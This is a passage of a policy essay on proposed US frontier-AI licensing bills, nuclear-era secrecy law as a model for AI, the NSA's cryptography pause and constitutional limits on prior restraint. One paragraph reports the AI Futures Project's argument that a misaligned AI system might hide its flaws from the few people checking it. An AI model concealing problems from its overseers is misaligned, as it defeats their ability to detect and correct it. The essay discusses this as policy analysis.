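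The panels would score applications partly on the applicant's reputation. Mowshowitz saw the point of this, because a company determined to get around the rules can game any fixed checklist. But a developer could spend a fortune on a model without knowing what would get it a permit, and an administration could refuse someone it disliked. He gave Elon Musk as an example. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026, the risk of such a refusal looks more serious than it did in 2024.

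Open models would struggle to get a permit. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't trace users, prevent risky modifications or shut the model down, and the panels would score developers on all three. Under the bill, the panels would also have to consider the benefits of openness, but Mowshowitz could not see how a high-concern model with open weights would pass.

Anyone who trained a model after the agency had refused a permit could face 10 to 25 years in prison. In an emergency, the president could suspend permits, halt all frontier AI work and seize model weights for up to a year. The power to seize weights comes closest to the ownership provisions of the 1946 Act, although it is temporary and requires a declared emergency.

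A year later the center published a narrower version, Center for AI Policy (2025), which exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on training. Private auditors would certify that a developer's safeguards were enough to prevent a catastrophe. A federal office would review the audit and could demand more before issuing a deployment permit.

Both versions only resemble the 1946 Act. Unlike under a licensing monopoly, companies own what they build and any company may apply. But an agency with that much discretion at four stages could limit frontier development to a few favored firms, which would then hold something like a monopoly through their permits.

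### The ATOMIC Act

U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, has the narrowest scope of the 2026 bills. It would set up tests for nuclear risks under the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the weapons stockpile. Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9965 on July 27.

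*Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a program much like the one in S. 2938. National laboratories would test the most advanced systems, the department would report to Congress within a year, and the program would last seven years. Unlike S. 2938, the ATOMIC Act protects developers' trade secrets.

According to the Deseret News (2026), the bill's list of "AI nuclear incidents" includes helping someone build a bomb, losing control of nuclear material, and generating Restricted Data, the category of secrets that the 1946 Act created. If Zhang and Henderson are right that a model's answers can be Restricted Data, a laboratory report that a model produced some could also be good evidence that its developer had reason to know of the danger.

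The two accounts differ on who is covered. The sponsor's office gives a single test, $2 billion invested in AI development over five years. The Deseret News adds an alternative test based on compute, 10^26 operations "per second". The "per second" must be a mistake, because compute thresholds count the total operations in training, and reaching that speed would take roughly 100 billion of today's best chips.

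When asked whether the bill might hold back innovation, Maloy's aide Andrew Caprio said that it was research and "not putting guardrails on it". Participation in the study would be compulsory, but the bill would not create any licenses, so it is even further from a licensing monopoly than S. 2938.

Caprio also argued that testing the biggest developers' models would effectively test smaller developers' models too, because many smaller developers train their models on the bigger models' answers. At best, this is true of what the models know. A small model might learn the same dangerous facts from a large one without learning to refuse dangerous requests, and the laboratories would have tested only the large model, which does refuse them.

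### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. It has 45 sections, many of them on subjects such as schools and labor data. On July 23 they introduced the part on frontier AI as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

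The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three groups of developers, each with all the duties of the group before it:

- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations publishes a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, before or when it releases the model. It also tells the Commerce Department about serious incidents, such as stolen weights or loss of control.
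- A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. It must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and have an outsider audit every year whether it follows the plan.
- A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. It must also hire an independent verification organization to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

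This bill requires a government license for auditors of the largest companies but not for developers, so a company could train and release a model without asking anyone for permission.

Under the bill, precautions are good enough if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A private auditor would have to estimate a new model's value to the whole country and compare it with a small chance of disaster. Two honest auditors could easily reach opposite conclusions, and a very profitable model might justify a great deal of risk.

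The companies pay their auditors, and Bullock warns that auditors tend to compete to cause the least trouble when developers choose and pay them. He made this point about an Illinois law with vague audit standards, and he thinks federal rules could prevent the problem. Under U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Commerce Department must revoke an auditor's license if the models it verified prove inadequately protected, unless the auditor had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives auditors a strong incentive to inspect carefully, or at least to record every doubt.

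Bullock also complained that the June draft did not make clear what would happen to a developer whose precautions were inadequate. The July bill partly addresses this. If an auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final order 90 days, renewable on a fresh finding. The company can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. The penalty for breaking an order is up to $10 million per violation per day, or about 7% of OpenAI's daily revenue.

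Unlike S. 2938's ban, this power would have covered the agents in the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic would also have received written reasons and a hearing over Fable, which it did not get in June. The bill makes these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But Commerce justified its June letter by pointing to foreign military users, and it might argue that this is a different ground from catastrophic risk and send the same letter again.

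An order that comes after release cannot recall published weights, so for open models only a check before release would do much good.

The FRONTIER Act would also interfere less with the states than the June draft, which would have blocked any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. Bullock thought that provision would do more harm than the rest of the draft would do good. The new bill would block new state duties only on the subjects it covers itself: transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. Bullock had already called that kind of trade very reasonable.

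### Copying the 1954 Act

*AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), by two authors from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues for licensing AI on the model of the 1954 Atomic Energy Act. Congress passed that law the year after President Eisenhower admitted to the United Nations, in December 1953, that the United States no longer had a monopoly on atomic weapons. The article concludes that a country with a powerful rival and a disruptive technology needs one clear federal system that encourages commercial development.

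AI's situation looks more like that of 1954 than that of 1946, because by 1954 the United States had a rival and wanted private companies to build reactors. A law modeled on the 1954 Act would presumably require approval twice. A developer would apply before a very large training run, as a utility applied for a construction permit, and again with test results before deploying the model, as a utility applied to load fuel. The Center for AI Policy's bill comes closest to this among the AI proposals. The 1954 Act ended the government's monopoly, at least over reactors, so a law copied from it would require licenses without creating a government monopoly.

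A reactor stays much the same for decades, and one operating license can last for most of that time. Developers replace their AI models every few months, so if every new model needed both steps, the regulator would have to work far faster than the AEC ever did.

The National Interest article praises a system that also made the AEC promote the industry it regulated. Walker and Wellock blame that conflict for the loss of confidence in the AEC's safety work. The FRONTIER Act risks repeating the mistake because it gives the emergency powers to the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business. Adopting the 1954 licensing system without this conflict would require a separate regulator, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

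| Proposal | What a developer needs before release | Who can stop a model | Nuclear precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | To take part in testing and hand over material on request | Nobody, if the developer complies | Resembles the 1946 Act slightly |
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | Up to four permits | The new agency; the president in an emergency | Resembles the 1954 Act |
| ATOMIC Act | To give access for nuclear-risk tests | Nobody, by its sponsors' account | Uses Restricted Data |
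| FRONTIER Act | A public report; audits for bigger companies | Secretary of Commerce, for imminent catastrophic risk | None |
| Law on the 1954 pattern | A permit to build and a license to operate | The regulator | Names the 1954 Act |

### Regulating companies instead of models

Finn (2026), in *Beyond FLOPs*, calls the choice of which models to cover the threshold question behind every AI policy. Drafters have been moving away from relying on compute alone to make that choice. The Center for AI Policy changed its cutoff from 10^24 operations in 2024 to $1 billion of spending in 2025, the ATOMIC Act uses $2 billion, and the FRONTIER Act combines compute with revenue and spending.

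The case for regulating companies is fairly strong. A company's spending can be checked in its accounts, and a new algorithm doesn't suddenly make that figure meaningless. Much of the danger also comes from how a company behaves across all its work, such as how well it guards its weights, what it lets its agents do internally, and whether its staff can report problems. Testing a single model doesn't measure these things. OpenAI's flawed isolation in July was one such failing, and a rule for companies could have required better isolation regardless of the model.

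A spending test also exempts a startup that modifies another company's published model. It resembles the 1954 Act more than a rule for models does, because the AEC licensed a utility to operate its plant and did not require it to justify each batch of electricity.

However, a company test misses any small group with an efficient method or a stolen model. A regulator would also still need a way to choose which of a large company's hundreds of models to examine closely, and compute is a convenient first filter.

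The FRONTIER Act is meant to have both, but its definitions exempt some developers from the stricter rules. A developer falls into the higher tiers only if both its revenue and its spending are high. A laboratory that raised $20 billion from investors, spent it all on building superintelligence, and sold nothing would not even count as a "large" developer, because its revenue would be below $50 million. It would need no safety plan or audit, and it would have to publish a report on a model only if it released that model. Commerce could still issue an emergency order if it learned of the danger in time. Replacing "both" with "either" in the definition would fix this, but it might also cover companies with high revenue and modest AI budgets.

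The bill's rule for updating thresholds is odder. It requires the Commerce Department to consider better algorithms when it reviews the thresholds every two years, but allows it only to raise them. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. In the example above, if an equally dangerous model appeared at 5 × 10^25 operations, the department could only ask Congress for help.

A sensible law would probably use company size to decide who must have security, audits and controls on internal use, and a model's measured abilities to decide whether it needs a check before release. The regulator would then use compute only to decide where to look first. The agency would need the power to raise or lower the thresholds, perhaps with a chance for Congress to object.

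### Incumbents and delay

Critics of licensing often argue that it protects the companies that already have licenses. A newcomer pays about as much as a large company for the lawyers and paperwork a permit requires, but has far fewer customers to spread the cost over. Large companies also help write the rules. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders.

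How much these requirements would hinder newcomers depends on the bill. Few newcomers can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, so the price of chips is a bigger barrier to them than paperwork. Companies that build on other people's models are most at risk, and S. 2938 would expose them to its full fine. The FRONTIER Act is much more lenient toward small developers. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill includes fee exemptions and support for small businesses, but it also gives points for reputation, which would favor established firms.

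The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill on extreme national security risks, states that new requirements should not "bar new entrants", but only as an opinion of Congress. The 1946 Act's clauses against exclusive licenses and monopolies were binding, and a drafter could copy them into an AI law almost word for word.

Delay is harder to avoid if the approval process is to be meaningful. Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, a developer would need one permit before training and another before deployment. At 60 days each, the two would take four months, even if the other two permits run in parallel and nobody appeals. That is a long time for a model that newer ones will overtake within months, especially with Chinese developers only some months behind. The bill also allows for the possibility that the agency would lack the staff to meet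 its deadlines.

The other bills, S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act, avoid the delay by not requiring approval before release. A middle course would let a developer release a model after a short fixed wait, say 30 days, unless the regulator objected with reasons. That would limit the delay a slow agency could cause, but an understaffed agency would let dangerous models through by default. A mandatory wait would also raise legal problems, since courts may treat a license to publish a model as a limit on speech.

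Bullock makes a good argument for starting with a modest law. Agencies take a long time to hire experts and learn how to regulate something this technical, and they can't do it in days or months once an emergency begins. Even a program without the power to block a model would give the government people who know how to test one, and they could competently run approval regulation if Congress later wanted it.

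### The bills in Congress

S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that almost a year later the two senators were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has four cosponsors besides Obernolte and Trahan. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action through early September other than the bill's referral to two House committees on July 23. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

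In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a stronger bill. It would legally require AI companies to take reasonable precautions (a "duty of care"), let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The power to block models is closer to approval regulation than anything in the FRONTIER Act's ordinary procedures.

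Advocacy groups asked for more in a September 16 letter to Senate leaders. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organizations called for mandatory government safety standards and independent evaluation of models before both internal and external use. They wanted states to remain free to add stricter rules. In the letter, they did not ask for a licensing agency or a government monopoly.

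President Trump remained opposed to regulation and Congress was far from agreement, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). S. 2938, the ATOMIC Act and the FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers have passed them by then. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any that lapse.

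## Making AI research and model weights secret by law

The licensing bills regulate models and the companies that build them. None would stop a researcher from publishing a cheaper way to train a model, and the FRONTIER Act would make developers publish more than they otherwise might. A law modeled on Restricted Data would control knowledge, including knowledge that private people produced with their own money. None of the main bills in Congress, including the ATOMIC Act, would do that for AI, but in late 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) was considering something close to it for one branch of mathematics.

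### The pause on code-breaking research

According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, and some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies restricted access to the findings and kept their methods to themselves.

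The NSA was also weighing permanent rules. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, reports that people in the AI industry might need government clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The NSA might also be the first to see any significant code-breaking result, and companies might have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses. It is unclear whether the rules would be binding or which agency would enforce them. Like the 1946 Act, they would combine clearances with early government review, but they would cover what people discover with AI, while a born-secret law for AI would mostly cover how to build it.

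One source told Reuters that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. By those figures, the pause used up about two-thirds of the American lead, if Chinese labs are as close in cryptography as they are in general. Some foreign cryptographers also risked having the U.S. government classify their work and forbid them to see it. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects foreign companies to do the research that Americans cannot: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Sam Altman of OpenAI, however, said that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

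The NSA has mixed motives because part of its job is breaking codes. If it learns of a weakness first, it can exploit the weakness for spying while banks and hospitals remain exposed. In this case it warned the public on December 2, sooner than the companies had expected, and Google and Mozilla then sped up their moves to stronger encryption. A statute could require such warnings by setting a deadline for notifying the operators of affected systems.

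### Drafting a born-secret rule for AI

Ordinary classification requires an official's decision and mainly covers information that the government owns, produces or controls. That would be enough for a state AI program, because if the government owned the models or paid contractors to train them, officials could classify the work as they already do for military aircraft. The law would need a born-secret rule only to cover private research.

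Suppose a Canadian researcher at a private American laboratory finds a change to the training procedure that halves the compute a frontier model needs. Today her employer can usually publish the method or keep it as a trade secret. Under an AI version of Restricted Data, the method would be secret as soon as she thought of it, if it met the legal definition.

The definition of what must be kept secret is the hardest part of such a law to write. The 1946 Act defined secret data by subject, and a physicist could usually tell whether she was working on atomic weapons or the material for them. A similar phrase for AI, such as "all data concerning the training of frontier models", would cover the mathematics in an introductory course. A definition based on effects would be narrower, covering perhaps any unpublished method that cuts training compute by half. But a researcher would not know whether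 her idea qualified until she had tested it, and by then she might already have discussed it with colleagues.

Even the nuclear definition left scientists unsure what they could publish or discuss. Critics urged the AEC to issue detailed lists of what fell outside it, according to Cliffipedia's entry *Born secret*. The Department of Energy did not put its classification policy into regulations until 1998, 52 years after the Act. According to Quist, these regulations list 14 areas presumed to be unclassified and 6 presumed to be classified. An AI law could begin with similar lists, which would have to be public to be useful.

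The researcher and every colleague who worked on the method would next need a clearance. The AEC eventually used two grades, a "Q" clearance for everything and an "L" clearance for the least sensitive secrets. An AI law might do the same, so that an engineer who maintains the computers would need less vetting than someone who knows the whole training recipe. The researcher is Canadian, so she would also need an exemption from any citizenship rule to keep working on her own idea.

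A researcher who wanted to publish would have to submit the paper for review first. Physicists set up a voluntary review system in June 1940, before the United States entered the war. A committee under Gregory Breit, a member of the National Academy of Sciences, read papers on nuclear fission and sent the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Journals would eventually print those papers with their original dates, so that the authors got credit for being first. An AI law could also let papers keep their original dates, and it could give reviewers a deadline. But compulsory review, unlike Breit's voluntary system, would be a prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before publication, and American courts presume such bans unconstitutional.

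The Atomic Energy Act forbids passing Restricted Data to an unauthorized person, but not coming up with it. The Canadian researcher would commit no offense by making her discovery, but she might by describing it to a colleague without a clearance. Because the AI definition is so uncertain, it would be unfair to punish her unless an official had told her in writing that the method was secret. That protection would also make the rule much like ordinary classification, since it would have little practical effect until an official decided that a method was secret.

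Finally, the law needs a way to declassify information. Since 1954, officials have had a duty to keep Restricted Data under continuous review, and the 1998 regulations direct them to release information when there is "significant doubt" about the need for secrecy. Those rules may be too slow for AI, because a training method can be out of date in a year, while facts about how a bomb works stay useful for decades. Secrecy for AI information should probably expire after about 12 months unless an official renews it and gives reasons.

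### The argument from espionage

Harris and Harris (2025), the founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI, make the fullest security case in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They spent a year studying how the government could protect a project to build AI far more capable than people at every task, and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, special forces operators and staff at the leading labs. They concluded that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all of the leading American labs, and that the United States has no lead over China until it secures them. Much of their evidence comes from anonymous interviews and is heavily redacted, so outsiders can't easily check how bad the problem is.

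Harris and Harris want vetting that covers researchers' travel history and where their families live, along with continuous monitoring of their communications and inspections of their personal phones and laptops. Officials they interviewed said the ordinary process for Top Secret clearances is too slow and misses information that anyone could find online. An executive order could probably create a better process, and would also let companies hire and dismiss people based on the results. These measures resemble the clearance rules in the 1946 Act, though Harris and Harris compare the whole effort to the Manhattan Project. Such clearances would not require a statute that makes private ideas secret from the moment they are conceived.

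Harris and Harris also recount a 2024 prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected that warning signs would eventually alarm the security agencies, and that the president would then consider ideas that had seemed outrageous, from locking down the labs to nationalizing the research. In the pause on cryptography, an alarming discovery led a security agency to seek control over who does the work and who hears about it. This fits the first part of the prediction fairly well, though so far it has happened in only one narrow field.

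The idea of classifying AI research had come up in Washington before that, according to two investors. In an interview that The Free Press published in December 2024, Marc Andreessen said Biden administration officials had told him in meetings that the government classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics underneath AI. The meetings took place in May 2024 and helped persuade him to endorse Donald Trump, according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024).

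His business partner Ben Horowitz tells a similar story in The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*. Horowitz told a White House official that restricting AI models would amount to outlawing math. The official replied that the government could do that, and had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s.

Andreessen also concluded that the officials wanted to leave AI to two or three large companies. TechCrunch reported that Altman, who had also attended meetings with the administration, disputed that description. His denial does not settle whether anyone made the remark about physics. The two investors support each other on that point, but they run the same firm and both had reasons to oppose regulation. Even if an official made the remark, it would not show that the administration had a plan. The remark also overstates how complete nuclear secrecy was, because the 1954 Act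 led the AEC to release much of the information that the 1946 Act had kept secret.

### Weights, training methods and published papers

A secrecy law could cover model weights, unpublished training methods or published research. The case for secrecy is much better for weights than for published research.

A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Nobody can memorize that or reveal it in conversation, so weights are more like a dangerous material than an idea. Companies also plan training runs months ahead, which gives officials plenty of time to designate the weights as secret, so a born-secret rule would add very little. The company's ability to keep thieves out matters more. The highest of RAND's five security levels requires a completely isolated network, rigorous inspection of devices and formal checks on key hardware. A former Israeli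 cyber operative told Harris and Harris that this level would be "really hard" to reach.

Congress has already written a milder secrecy rule that might suit AI research and model weights. In the late 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted to protect information about how private power plants guarded their nuclear material, but it could not classify the information because it did not concern a government program. In 1980 Congress let the commission control such details as "Safeguards Information" without classifying them. According to Quist, legislators chose to test whether disclosure "could reasonably be expected to have" a significant adverse effect. They rejected "could have" because it would have let the commission withhold information without showing any real probability of harm, and "is likely to" because it would have required better than even odds.

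AI data centers have secrets of the same kind. A former special forces operator told Harris and Harris that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of a data center worth about $2 billion, and the site's security chief thought repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris left out the details at their sources' request. A rule like the one from 1980 would legally require anyone who learns such details on the job to keep them secret, without restricting access to scientific knowledge.

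Unpublished training methods are harder to keep secret. Researchers at the leading labs generally told Harris and Harris that some single insights could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. In a hypothetical example, a stolen insight lets a rival spend $1 billion on a model that would otherwise have cost $10 billion. Savings that large are a strong reason for secrecy, but there is reason to doubt that it would last, because guards and isolated networks can't stop researchers from telling others what they know.

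Clearances would not solve this without serious drawbacks. A senior researcher at one leading lab estimated that well over half of the researchers at such labs were born abroad and that a large share were Chinese nationals. Harris and Harris describe how the Chinese government puts pressure on people, including some American citizens, through their relatives in China, but they also call Chinese researchers invaluable to American AI. They would expand the Limited Access Authorization, a program that helps the national laboratories employ foreigners. A strict citizenship rule would force out many of the best researchers, and some would probably take what they knew to a competitor overseas.

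Rivals can also find the same methods on their own. The Chinese company DeepSeek published three fairly simple techniques from its V3 model that, by Harris and Harris's estimate, made its computing more than ten times as efficient. American labs develop similar improvements in private. The 1954 Act treats even information about other countries' atomic programs as Restricted Data, so an AI law that copied it carelessly could make a method from a published Chinese paper secret in the United States. The drafter would need to exempt anything already public anywhere in the world.

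Secrecy about an idea did help in 1940. American physicists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would be an excellent moderator, the material in a nuclear reactor that slows neutrons so that they can split more atoms. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it for their key experiments. The unpublished paper could have corrected their mistake. AI developers can often test a training method on a small model first, so a rival's mistake is likely to last months, whereas the German one lasted for the rest of the war. A delay of a few months could still matter if the lead over that rival is only 90 days.

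Secrecy would not work for research that is already public, because foreign laboratories already have access to it. Even the Department of Energy, which can sometimes classify new information in a subject it had declassified, can do so only if the information has not spread widely. A ban on future papers would bind only American researchers. In their statement on cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. They added that people come to trust an encryption system after repeated attempts to break it have failed, which requires that people be free to try.

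### Who would check a secret model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that secrecy would make AGI more dangerous. The group expects a company that gets close to AGI to hide it from competitors, critics and most of the government. The company would bring in the White House, partly for help with security, and the president would then be inclined to see a whistleblower as a traitor. Perhaps a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the system was "aligned", meaning that it had the goals its developers intended. A similarly small group would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

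Unlike an ordinary software fault, a misaligned system might try to keep people from noticing the problem. The group thinks that with so few people looking, the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman system that its owners trust. If the system were aligned, those few people would have unprecedented power over everyone else. The group also points out that the Soviet Union learned the Manhattan Project's secret even though it was kept from Congress.

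The group is not confident in this forecast of how people would behave, but the wartime record supports part of it. General Groves let people know only what they needed for their own jobs. According to Quist, that policy significantly delayed the project at least once and allegedly almost led to an accidental chain reaction at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge. In 1980 the writer Aryeh Neier warned that officials could use the born-secret doctrine to suppress reporting on nuclear accidents and contamination. Under a similar AI law, companies that already prefer to stay silent would be legally required to do so.

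The group proposes guarding the weights and opening up nearly everything else. Once a model reached certain scores, the company would publish how well its best internal systems performed. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to the models the company used internally. The company would also publish a "safety case", a document explaining why it believes its systems do not endanger the public, and employees could criticize that document without asking permission. The group estimates that these measures would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into looking for problems. It accepts that some bad actors would learn certain things sooner.

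Like the AI Futures Project, Harris and Harris assume that China already knows most of what the American labs know. The AI Futures Project concludes that openness gives away little, because China will find out anyway, while Harris and Harris conclude that the labs should stop leaking their future discoveries. Secrecy would protect a real lead only if better security can work against a determined state. Otherwise, the law would mostly keep information from Americans. Harris and Harris do share the AI Futures Project's worry about concentrated power, and want safeguards similar to the nuclear chain of command so that no single person or small group controls the technology.

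The compromise works well for weights, because outsiders can test a model without a copy of it, but less well for training methods. A developer's claim that its model is safe often depends on how it trained the model, and outsiders who can't see the training have to judge from the model's behavior. A law could let a small panel of outside scientists with clearances examine the methods, while thousands of others tested the model. That would be much less scrutiny than the group wants, but far more than the Manhattan Project had.

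Another danger is that the rules themselves become secret, which has partly happened already. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without public explanation, and compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that in mid-October the White House's unpublished testing framework still left open whether companies could share their models with foreign governments. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy also favors large companies, because the White House largely left open-source developers out when it previewed the framework.

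A secrecy statute could avoid repeating this by requiring officials to publish the list of covered subjects and the number of models and papers they block each year. It would also have to let employees report concerns to a congressional committee without fear of prosecution, because the penalties would otherwise silence the people most likely to notice a dangerous model.

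## Whether the courts would uphold such a law

A law that made AI research secret would be much harder to defend in court than a licensing law. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) is the most detailed analysis of the legal weak points in licensing frontier models and classifying AI research. Mark and Scher consider both policies sound. Alex Mark, a research fellow, did most of the work under the supervision of Aaron Scher of MIRI. MIRI cautions on the project's web page, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), that the topic is outside its team's expertise and that the analysis is a starting point. Some of the paper's claims need correcting against the cases it cites.

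Government ownership raises the fewest constitutional doubts. The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation, so Congress could force the owners of an AI company to sell, though a court might have to set the price. A president could not do this alone, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Courts have given little guidance on when a milder regulation counts as a taking and so requires compensation, according to an article in the legal publication Lawfare. But the Supreme Court held in a 1984 case about the chemical company Monsanto that trade secrets can be property, so developers could claim compensation under a law that made them hand over weights or training methods. Mark and Scher think blocking the release of a finished model might also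 require payment.

### Bans on publishing research

A prior restraint stops speech before anyone hears it. English law once allowed such restraints on the press, and one purpose of the First Amendment was to keep them out of the United States, according to Open Casebook's *Prior Restraints*. Courts treat them more harshly than punishment after publication, because an author punished afterward has at least made the idea public. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper. The Court left room for restraints in narrow cases, such as to block publication of troopships' sailing dates in wartime.

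The Court applied this rule to national security in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. The Nixon administration wanted to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. Classification did not itself prevent the newspapers from printing it, so the government had to ask the courts for an order, which the Supreme Court refused by six votes to three. Mark and Scher conclude that a ban on publishing AI research would have to meet a test from this case, which requires the government to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people".

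The test comes from Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion, which only one other justice joined, although they cite it to the opinion of the whole Court. The Court's short opinion held that the government had a heavy burden of justification and had not met it. A later court could therefore choose a somewhat different test. A drafter should still plan for Stewart's version, since the one judge who has ruled on born-secret information applied it.

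That judge was Robert Warren, who heard the case against *The Progressive* over Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine had sent the article to the Department of Energy in February 1979 and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. They replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine declined, and the government sued on March 8. Later that month, the lawyer Goodale explained in *'Born Classified'* (1979) that the government's theory did not require it to prove that anyone had stolen or leaked a document.

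The injunction that Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, issued on March 26 covered only the Restricted Data in the article. The magazine remained free to attack nuclear secrecy in general. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry to build, but he found that it could help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers on three grounds:

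- They were a history of events between three and twenty years old.
- The government had given no convincing reason why publishing them would threaten national security, beyond some embarrassment.
- No specific statute had forbidden their publication, whereas the Atomic Energy Act forbade disclosure of Restricted Data.

Warren relied most on what he called a "disparity of risk". A wrong ruling against the magazine would infringe freedom of the press but could be corrected later, whereas one against the government could lead to nuclear war. He was uneasy enough to offer the two sides mediation by a panel of five before he issued the order.

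According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, Warren heard the magazine's request to lift the injunction in a closed session in June and issued a classified ruling. Other newspapers then published the secret, the government gave up, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November 1979. No appeals court ever decided whether Warren was right. A trial judge's ruling does not bind even the other judges in the same district, though Mark and Scher write only that Warren's does not bind courts outside his jurisdiction. The born-secret rule has survived since 1946 mostly because hardly anyone has challenged it.

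The case gives only modest support to a similar rule for AI. If a researcher published a way to halve the compute needed for a frontier model, her paper would harm nobody until someone else read it, obtained enough chips, trained a model and misused it. On a strict reading of Stewart's test, that harm is neither direct nor immediate. Warren read the test more loosely. He accepted that a country would need time and a large industry to use Morland's article, but held that speeding up the country's work was harm enough. By that reasoning, a training method that saved a rival several months might also meet the test.

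But Warren had far better evidence of danger than the government could offer for most AI research. Everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, and 26 years after the first American test, only five countries had one. He found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public. American officials would struggle to show the same about a training method if a Chinese laboratory might publish it within months. Mark and Scher accept that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones. They advise Congress to avoid blanket bans on research and to restrict only findings that meet the Stewart test.

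A newly discovered way to break encryption in current use could meet that standard, because someone with enough computing power could use it against banks or hospitals without first building a new AI system. The NSA's idea of reviewing code-breaking results would therefore be easier to defend than a secrecy rule for AI training in general, although the government would still have to prove that each result is dangerous. Mark and Scher expect strong protection for university research and probably somewhat less for company research. The difference might not help the government much, because company researchers often publish in the same journals as academics.

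The government has more freedom to restrict what people publish if they have agreed to secrecy. Most employees of American intelligence agencies sign contracts to submit their writings for review for the rest of their lives. *Till Death Do Us Part* (Casey 2016) explains that this is a prior restraint, but that the Supreme Court has upheld it. Government ownership of frontier models would make secrecy legally simpler, because the government could probably require the same of every contractor who worked on them. It could not as easily impose such a contract on a private researcher who had never asked for access to government secrets.

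Prosecuting researchers after they publish would avoid the need for an injunction, but a trial can force the government to reveal more of what it wants to hide. Officials often prefer to discipline leakers administratively, but they cannot discipline outsiders this way. Prosecutors tend to use laws other than the Atomic Energy Act when they can. In 2008 they used the espionage statutes to charge Ben-Ami Kadish, who had given an Israeli agent roughly 150 documents, some of them about nuclear weapons.

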